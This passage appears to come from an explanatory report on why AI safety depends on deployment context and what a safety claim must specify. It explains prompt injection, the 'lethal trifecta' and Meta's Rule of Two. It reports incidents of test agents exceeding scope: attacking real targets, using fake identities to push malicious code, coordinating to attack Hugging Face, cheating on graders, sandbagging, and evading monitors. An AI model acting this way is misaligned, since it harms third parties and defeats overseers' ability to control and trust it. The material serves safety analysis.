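In the coding agent, the scaffold parses the text as a tool call and sends the command to the database with the company's live credentials. The database accepts the credentials, deletes the records and returns the number of rows deleted. The scaffold adds that number to M's context, and M continues with the next step. No part of this loop checks the command against what the company wanted.

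The agent did more damage mainly because it gave M more access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. If the company had given the agent an account that could read customer records but not delete them, the same command would have produced only an error message.

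The two settings also differ in whose text M reads. The analyst picks the passages herself. The coding agent may read bug reports from strangers, web pages and other people's code, and any of that text can push M toward a harmful command.

The analyst reads each answer before asking for the next, whereas the agent can run many steps before anyone looks. A vendor can make the scaffold stop for approval before each command, but that slows the work, and some vendors are moving toward fewer stops. Willison noted that by September 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code carries out most actions without asking first.

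Some of the agent's actions are easier to undo than others. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. If the company backs up its database every night, it can restore the deleted records but loses the day's changes. It can't recall an email or a password that the agent has sent to an outsider.

Finally, the analyst always sees what the model does, because her work is to read the output. The software company has to assign someone to monitor its agent, or build software to do so. Otherwise, it may first learn of the deletion from its customers.

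The notebook still carries some risk. If M gets a company's debt wrong and the analyst recommends the shares, her clients can lose a lot of money. But the error only affects them if she misses it, and she can check M's figure against the original report. If she gave M her database password and let it run code by itself, her notebook would become an agent, even though M hadn't changed.

### How small errors add up

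If the chance of an error at each step is p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, that comes to 2% over 20 steps, 18% over 200 steps and 63% over 1,000.

An analyst who asks 200 questions in a year also has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. But she reads each answer before she uses it, and a mistake in March doesn't usually affect her question in April. The agent may take its 200 steps in one afternoon, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

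The 18% is only a rough guide, because errors in a real task are rarely independent and often cluster. Suppose M misinterprets one task in 50, makes errors in 5% of its steps, and makes none in the other 49 tasks. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 2% of 200-step runs contain an error, and those runs contain about ten each. A vendor who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect many runs with one small error or a few that go badly wrong.

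An early error can also cause later ones. After the deletion, M might find an empty table, assume it is meant to be empty, and rewrite other parts of the program to match. These later errors don't change the 18% chance that a run contains at least one error, but they make the runs that contain one much worse.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. A coding agent can run the company's tests, read the error messages and repair its work. If it catches nine errors in ten before they do harm, the chance of an uncaught error in 200 steps falls from 18% to 2%. This works for a misspelt name in the code but not for the deletion, because the records are already gone by the time M receives the result.

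Errors can also cluster across customers, as in the earlier common-cause examples. If M misreads one line of the instructions for a routine software upgrade, many companies whose agents perform that upgrade will get the same error at the same step.

### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

An attacker can cause M to make a mistake through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that M will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack can work because the scaffold joins the user's request and the outside text into one sequence of tokens. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison's explanation that language models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

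*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The coding agent has all three if it reads bug reports from the public. A stranger could file a report with a hidden instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address. M reads the report, the scaffold gives M access to the passwords, and the agent can connect to the internet.

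This theft requires all three capabilities. If the agent can't send anything out, it can read the passwords but can't deliver them to the attacker. If it holds no private data, it has nothing worth sending. And if it reads only text that the company wrote, the attacker can't give it the instruction. The risk therefore rises unevenly as a vendor adds features. Two of these capabilities can be fairly safe together, but adding the third can make data theft possible, even if it looks minor on its own.

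The four places where M runs differ a good deal in this respect.

| Where M runs | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way to send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's notebook | Company reports that she pastes in | Only what she pastes in | None |
| Retailer's chatbot | Customers' messages | Customers' orders | Its replies to customers |
| CV-screening tool | Applicants' CVs | The application it is scoring | None; the score goes to the recruiter |
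| Coding agent | Bug reports, web pages, outside code | Code, passwords and keys | Internet access |

The chatbot has all three capabilities, even though it has no internet access and can't change an order, because the customer who writes the untrusted text also receives the reply. If the software lets M look up any order, a customer may be able to get M to reveal somebody else's address. The retailer can prevent this outside the model by limiting each lookup to the logged-in customer's orders.

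In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new mail from any sender, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies. The rule says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
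- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains. Email-Bot has all three, so it could draft replies, but its owner would have to send them.

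Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. It therefore also covers an attacker who wants to delete the customer records rather than steal them.

The rule deals only with the worst effects of prompt injection, so a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes too far in labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". The wrong deletion at the start of this section involved no untrusted text. The CV-screening tool can't leak anything, but an applicant might still raise his own score with a hidden instruction. The rule also covers only a single session, which leaves a gap if the agent keeps notes. A stranger's text saved in the notes today is still untrustworthy when the agent reads it tomorrow with different permissions.

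Better models reduce the problem but have not removed it. OpenAI says its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing one of the three capabilities protects the company no matter how many times the attacker tries.

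### How much a score depends on the scaffold

The scaffold also changes how capable a model is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports Astra's scores in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

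ARC Prize's two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning affects the score a lot in the Standard scaffold but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, so no single number for "Astra's ability" would predict both columns. The Provider Adapter also achieved its better scores for less money, with the maximum-effort run costing about $17,000, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard scaffold.

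Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did so too, and reports that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement. Sol also scores higher with a better scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history.

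Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims an even larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It reports a score of 99.95% in its own scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents ran this test itself and has an interest in the result, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

These are only games, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. A developer that tests M in a simple scaffold may find that it can't complete some harmful task. A deployer could then make M capable of that task by giving it better memory and more tools, without changing its weights, so the developer's result is best read as a minimum estimate of what M can do.

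Safeguards change behaviour in a similar way. Mythos 5, the twin of Claude Fable 5, may answer a request that Fable 5's classifier blocks. An evaluator who switches the classifiers off learns what the model can do, but not how often a customer could get it to do those things. Both facts are useful, since the first shows what is at stake if the safeguards fail.

Refusals may also depend on the setting. A model can refuse a harmful request in chat with a single reply, but an agent may meet the same request as a long series of steps, most of which look harmless separately, and must recognise where they lead. A good refusal rate in chat is weak evidence about an agent, so developers need to test both. OpenAI says it has tested Astra on harmful requests in agentic settings, including requests for help with fraud, and that Astra acts more safely there than Sol.

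### Security tests that reached real people

In 2026, several organisations tested whether AI agents could break into computer systems, and some agents acted against real targets. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one of the clearest accounts. AISI set agents a challenge on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and ran it 122 times with seven models. To find out the most the models could do, AISI left internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off.

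In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent went further than the rest and tried to get harmful code added to a piece of open-source software. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it to approach strangers. None of them had broken out of its test environment. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and it discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It stopped every run within about an hour.

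The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several off-limits systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports ambiguities in how each side expected the tests to run. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this probably encouraged rule-breaking, but some agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed.

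AISI chose to leave internet access on, but in another case it was on by accident. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. A model that attacks a simulated target may be doing what the testers asked, but the same behaviour becomes a real intrusion if a wrong network setting lets the model reach real systems.

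The outside company was Irregular. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, notes that Irregular has also reported related incidents at other labs from the same test environment. AISI's list of similar cases includes a news report about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing. Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, as its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows. A testing contractor can therefore become a shared dependency for competing developers, much as a data centre can.

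### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, the repository of models. OpenAI let outside researchers study the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

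OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. But they all downloaded software through the same internal server, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Each agent was supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, but many had an impossible task because the test's makers hadn't realised that some of the weaknesses weren't exploitable. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead. They soon worked out what they had to submit, but concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring software would also check how they had found the answers. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly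 an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, so a mistaken belief that hundreds of agents shared was one of its causes.

This was an extreme case of correlated failure, but it's hard to say how much of it came from shared weights. The agents ran on several models, including Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Many had the same kind of broken task, and they could persuade and instruct each other. One agent coordinated much of the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that led back to it.

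Testing the agents one at a time would probably have missed much of this. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. AISI saw a smaller version of this when an agent left accounts and instructions online and later agents found and used them. A deployer that runs many copies of M needs to consider whether the copies can communicate, including through systems nobody designed for that purpose.

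METR's account is limited because its researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, didn't have quite all the messages, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

### Whether the setting explains everything

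After AISI published its report, Willison wrote that the agents' attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given them internet access and turned off the classifiers. On this view, we can learn more from the incident about AISI's set-up than about the models. AISI partly agrees, saying its own choices enabled the behaviour to some degree.

The models still behaved differently in that set-up. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained an unsanctioned action, compared with about 3% of Sol's 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

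These percentages are less reliable than they look. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that the two models worked under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what it left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI made a better comparison in its next study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which used language models to simulate the whole environment, including the internet, so no action could reach a real target. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed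 such an attack.

Even here, the setting affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person answering those requests might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, but would have had no chance to stop Sol's. AISI also warns that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

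A test by OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have trained Astra on similar situations, which would make the 0% less informative about unfamiliar ones. The rankings may also differ because the two tests provoke different behaviour.

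Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it at least sometimes. Sol attempted it in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8%. So Sol's rate of going out of bounds was 6.3%, 12.6% or 48%, depending on the test and on what counted as out of bounds. A deployer can't assume any of these rates will hold in its own product.

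Differences in ability between models are clearer. In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while Sol failed every time. A company that replaced Sol with Astra and changed nothing else could therefore make its agent far more dangerous if someone misused it.

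Those results also depend on the set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. But AISI says that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

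Researchers also disagree about why some models behave better than others in the same setting. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how far alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as its developer and users intend, had contributed to the July incident, and Anthropic made its own analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were in a test. Some of the improvement should carry over to products if it came from better training, but if the models were recognising the test, they might behave no better than Mythos 5 in an agent with live credentials.

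## What a claim that a model is safe must specify

The claim "M is safe" may be true for the analyst's notebook but false for the software company's coding agent, even though both run the same checkpoint. Some researchers conclude that nobody should make such a claim about a model on its own, while others think it makes sense for certain harms.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in March 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email itself may look ordinary, mentioning a deadline and asking the reader to open a link. The malicious content is on the web page, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A developer could prevent this use only by stopping the model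 from writing ordinary work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property. He meant that some safety measures work best in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He objected to blanket rules for or against putting safety measures in the model.

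The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what determines whether harm occurs, and O'Keefe asks where to put a safeguard. A safeguard in the weights can reduce harm even if the weights alone don't determine how much harm occurs.

A little notation makes the disagreement clearer. Let R(m, c) be the rate at which model m causes a given harm in operating context c (the users, data, tools, permissions, safeguards and stakes among which it runs), and let t be the highest rate that people will accept. A claim about one product is

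R(m, c) ≤ t for a particular c

and a claim about the model itself is

R(m, c) ≤ t for every c in C

where C is the set of all plausible contexts. The claim about the model is much stronger, because a single bad context refutes it. For phishing it fails immediately, since C includes a criminal with a list of email addresses.

The model-level claim holds up best when the model lacks an ability in every plausible setting. If M can't help design a new chemical weapon even with good tools and an expert user, neither the analyst nor the retailer has to worry about that harm. Anthropic makes a claim of this kind in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on tests and safeguards published with the model. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce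 human experts. Since Anthropic can't claim inability for known weapons, it controls the context instead by adding biological safeguards around the model.

Even an inability claim can become outdated, because somebody may later build a better scaffold or a new tool, which would add a context to C that nobody could have tested when the claim was made.

Model-level claims matter most for open weights. Once people can download M, the developer can't control how they use it or which filters they run, so any protection the developer provides has to be in the weights. Since fine-tuning can remove a trained refusal, the developer would have to show that M still lacks the dangerous ability after a capable person has tried to add it by training. This makes the claim hardest to support for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can make a narrower claim, since it decides which filters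 run and whose accounts to close.

### How engineers certify a part for an unknown machine

Older safety-critical industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. These industries rarely ask whether a system is safe in general.

Suppose a railway claims that its new signals are acceptably safe on one line at speeds up to 160 km/h. The engineers divide that claim into smaller ones, such as the claim that a driver who sees a red signal has enough distance to stop. They support each smaller claim with calculations or tests, and an assessor can challenge any of them. If the railway later raises the speed limit to 200 km/h without changing the signals, the argument about stopping distance no longer holds.

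The developer of a foundation model doesn't know which products it will be used in. Car-part suppliers have a similar problem, and ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a procedure for it. A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a part not designed for any particular vehicle. The supplier lists its assumptions about the vehicle, develops and tests the part on those assumptions, and gives the list to the carmaker. The carmaker must check every assumption against the real vehicle.

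For example, a supplier might design a parking-brake controller for cars of up to 1,800 kg on slopes of up to 20%. If a carmaker wants to use it in a 2,400 kg van, the supplier's test results are still true, but they don't cover the van. Someone has to change the controller, change the van or show that the extra weight makes no difference.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows what can happen if nobody checks that reused software suits its new conditions. The rocket's guidance units ran Ariane 4 software that converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the number couldn't get that large on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the flight. The guidance unit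 shut down and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles hard to one side, and the rocket broke up.

The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The calculation that failed served no purpose after Ariane 5 had taken off. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path before the launch. The software had worked well for years on Ariane 4, so a claim that it was "proven" would have been accurate but would not have shown whether it would work on Ariane 5.

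Like the supplier of the parking-brake controller, the developer of a foundation model can test it only under assumed conditions. The carmaker can weigh the van to check an assumption about its weight, but a deployer can't easily check an assumption such as "customers will ask ordinary questions", because the input to a language model can be any text. The supplier also tests its part against a written specification of what the part must and must not do. Nobody has written such a specification for everything M might do, so "M passed its safety tests" means little unless we know which tests it passed.

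### The details that a claim needs

A claim about M has to give eight kinds of detail. Leaving out any of them can make a correct test result misleading.

A safety claim must first specify the exact checkpoint and its settings. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A security firm testing "Opus 5.5" through the ordinary service might therefore be measuring mostly Opus 4.8. A name can also cover several versions over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI originally launched.

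The claim must also specify the instructions and the scaffold, because they can change a score a great deal. In METR's June evaluation (METR, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. A deployer who writes new instructions can't assume the published rate still applies.

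Tools and permissions determine what an error can do. OpenAI says Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Tools and permissions matter for ordinary products too. If the retailer tests a chatbot that only answers questions and later lets it issue refunds, a wrong answer about a refund can become a wrong payment, a risk the original test didn't measure.

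Ordinary use and deliberate attacks need separate safety claims. OpenAI tested Astra with automated prompt injections hidden in outside content, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the earlier rate. With 1,000 attempts, the chance at the newer rate rises to 88%. OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra, so an attacker with different methods might do better than these figures suggest.

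A safety claim must also specify which safeguards were on during testing. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's refusals) on Astra without the safeguards that surround it in products, but tested its behaviour toward users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are reasonable, but a test with safeguards off probably overstates the failures a customer will see, and a test with them on may be of little use to a deployer who has switched them off.

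Two customers of one model can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two, like their predecessors, as one model in two configurations. According to Help Net Security, one of Opus 5.5's safeguards, which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context, applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A claim about "Opus 5.5 with its safeguards" is therefore ambiguous, even for identical requests sent on the same day.

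The claim must name the harm and the rate that people will tolerate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition suits a framework for the worst risks, and OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser ones. But a retailer could give thousands of customers false refund advice without coming near that threshold, so it can't judge the risk of such errors from a finding that M is below the threshold.

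A safety claim must also specify the test method, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers gave it a poor scaffold, or that it deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra could do the last of these without detection when the company pushed it to evade the monitors. Tests can also miss failures that appear only over longer use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

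Finally, a claim needs a date and a list of the changes that would void it, because a newer version of a model can be worse than the one tested. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, and OpenAI cancelled the release. A vendor that relied on the older model's results would have expected the newer one to behave better than it did.

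A new product can require a new safety claim even when the model stays the same. On 29 September, less than a month after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A week earlier, it had corrected Astra's results on the HealthBench benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. A deployer who saved only the first version of the card would miss both changes.

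### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 tests of its chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the upper bound with 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

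At a failure rate of 0.3%, a product used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests can't establish that. Showing with the same confidence that the product fails no more than once a day on average would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the retailer wrote ten scenarios and reworded each a hundred times, and M responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the retailer has in effect run ten tests. The upper bound is then 26%.

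It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of the customers write in a language that the testers didn't try, and M gives a tenth of them a harmful answer. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 2,000 failures in a million uses. Running another 100,000 tests in the original language would tighten the bound without revealing the problem.

Errors in marking can also hide failures. Evaluators often use another language model to mark the answers, because reading thousands of them takes too long. If the marker misses half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. The risk is greater if the marker is closely related to M and makes the same mistakes.

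Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so the bound doesn't apply to them. A chatbot could fail in only one in a million conversations with ordinary customers and still fail every time someone uses a particular odd phrase.

The bound also does not apply if the model recognises a test and behaves better in it. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress some of these limits. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations.

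### A testable version of "M is safe for customer service"

Here is an example of a complete safety claim about the retailer's chatbot. The numbers are invented, but a real retailer could fill in every line.

| Detail | The retailer's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoint and settings | The version of M dated 1 September, from the cloud company's service, with a fixed temperature |
| Instructions and scaffold | Version 12 of the retailer's system prompt, in the chat software now on its website |
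| Tools and permissions | The chatbot can read the logged-in customer's orders and cannot change anything |
| Users and attackers | Adult customers who write in English and are not trying to manipulate the chatbot |
| Safeguards | The cloud company's content filter is on |
| Harm and tolerated rate | A false statement about refunds or delivery that could cost the customer money, in fewer than 1 in 500 conversations |
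| Test method and effort | Staff read 5,000 conversations drawn at random from a month's trial; the chatbot passes if at most four contain such a statement |
| Date and expiry | October 2026; void after six months, or if the checkpoint, prompt, tools, filter or refund policy changes |

Nobody can prove "M is safe for customer service" wrong, but the new version fails if staff find a fifth false statement. The limit is four because, by the same kind of calculation as before, four failures in 5,000 conversations give an upper bound of about 0.18%, just under the tolerated 0.2%. Five failures would raise it to about 0.21%.

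A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would fail this test 56% of the time. To get fewer false alarms, the retailer has to read more conversations or accept a higher rate. It also has to decide whether 1 in 500 is good enough. With 20,000 conversations a day, that rate allows up to 40 costly mistakes, which may be fine if customers can easily get their money back.

The claim deliberately does not cover disclosing another customer's address. The retailer might tolerate that in at most one conversation in ten million, but it could never read enough conversations to prove so low a rate. It can get much better evidence by limiting database lookups to the logged-in customer's orders, because engineers can inspect and test that rule directly.

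Resistance to deliberate attacks needs a separate test. The retailer could hire people to spend two weeks trying to make the chatbot promise refunds it shouldn't, and to report what they tried, how long each attempt took and what succeeded. If no attempt succeeds, the retailer has learned that those people couldn't do it in two weeks, but it can't calculate a failure rate from that.

The same table for the coding agent would be much longer, mainly because of its tools and permissions. The developer of M couldn't complete either table alone, since it doesn't know the retailer's refund policy or which credentials the software company has given its agent.

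### Better than the last model

Many safety claims that developers publish are comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mostly claims that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent Codex, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

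The comparison helps someone who runs Sol decide whether to switch. It doesn't show whether Astra is safe enough, because the overview doesn't give the number of flags, which could have fallen from four to two or from 4,000 to 2,000. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, whose code, tools and habits may differ a lot from a customer's.

OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions. So Astra seems to misbehave less often, but OpenAI's monitoring may also be less likely to catch it when it does. The overview doesn't estimate how often Astra misbehaves without being caught, which a deployer who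 relies on such monitoring would need to know.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It adds that Anthropic's alignment testing still has limits. However, the system card reports that when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

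These results don't contradict each other. Opus 5.5 seems less likely than recent models to exceed its instructions on its own initiative, but more willing to follow a user's harmful instructions. A single "safety score" would hide this difference. The first tendency probably matters more to the software company, whose programmers are mostly honest. A company that offers an agent to anonymous members of the public would care at least as much about the second, and about whether the safeguards make up for it.

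### What an outside test covers

The Opus 5.5 announcement says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. METR (2026) tried to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Its capability testing consisted of five tasks, with API access over ten business days. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so readers should not take its involvement as an independent finding that the model is safe.

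METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. None of this makes METR's findings wrong, but a buyer can't use them as evidence about prompt injection, false refund advice or most other ways a product could fail.

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much one detail of the test method can matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. So METR had to decide how to score the attempts in which Sol cheated.

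| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks, which makes that estimate extremely uncertain. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

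The right scoring rule depends partly on the claim. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, because a program that only fools its tests is worthless. Someone worried that the model could attack computer systems should probably be more interested in the cheating, because it shows some skill at finding weaknesses. A headline that gave only "11 hours" or "270 hours" would omit the scoring rule behind the number.

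METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement couldn't settle the matter, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR specifies much of what a reader needs. It names the versions OpenAI supplied, including the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one, explains how it defined cheating, and notes that OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

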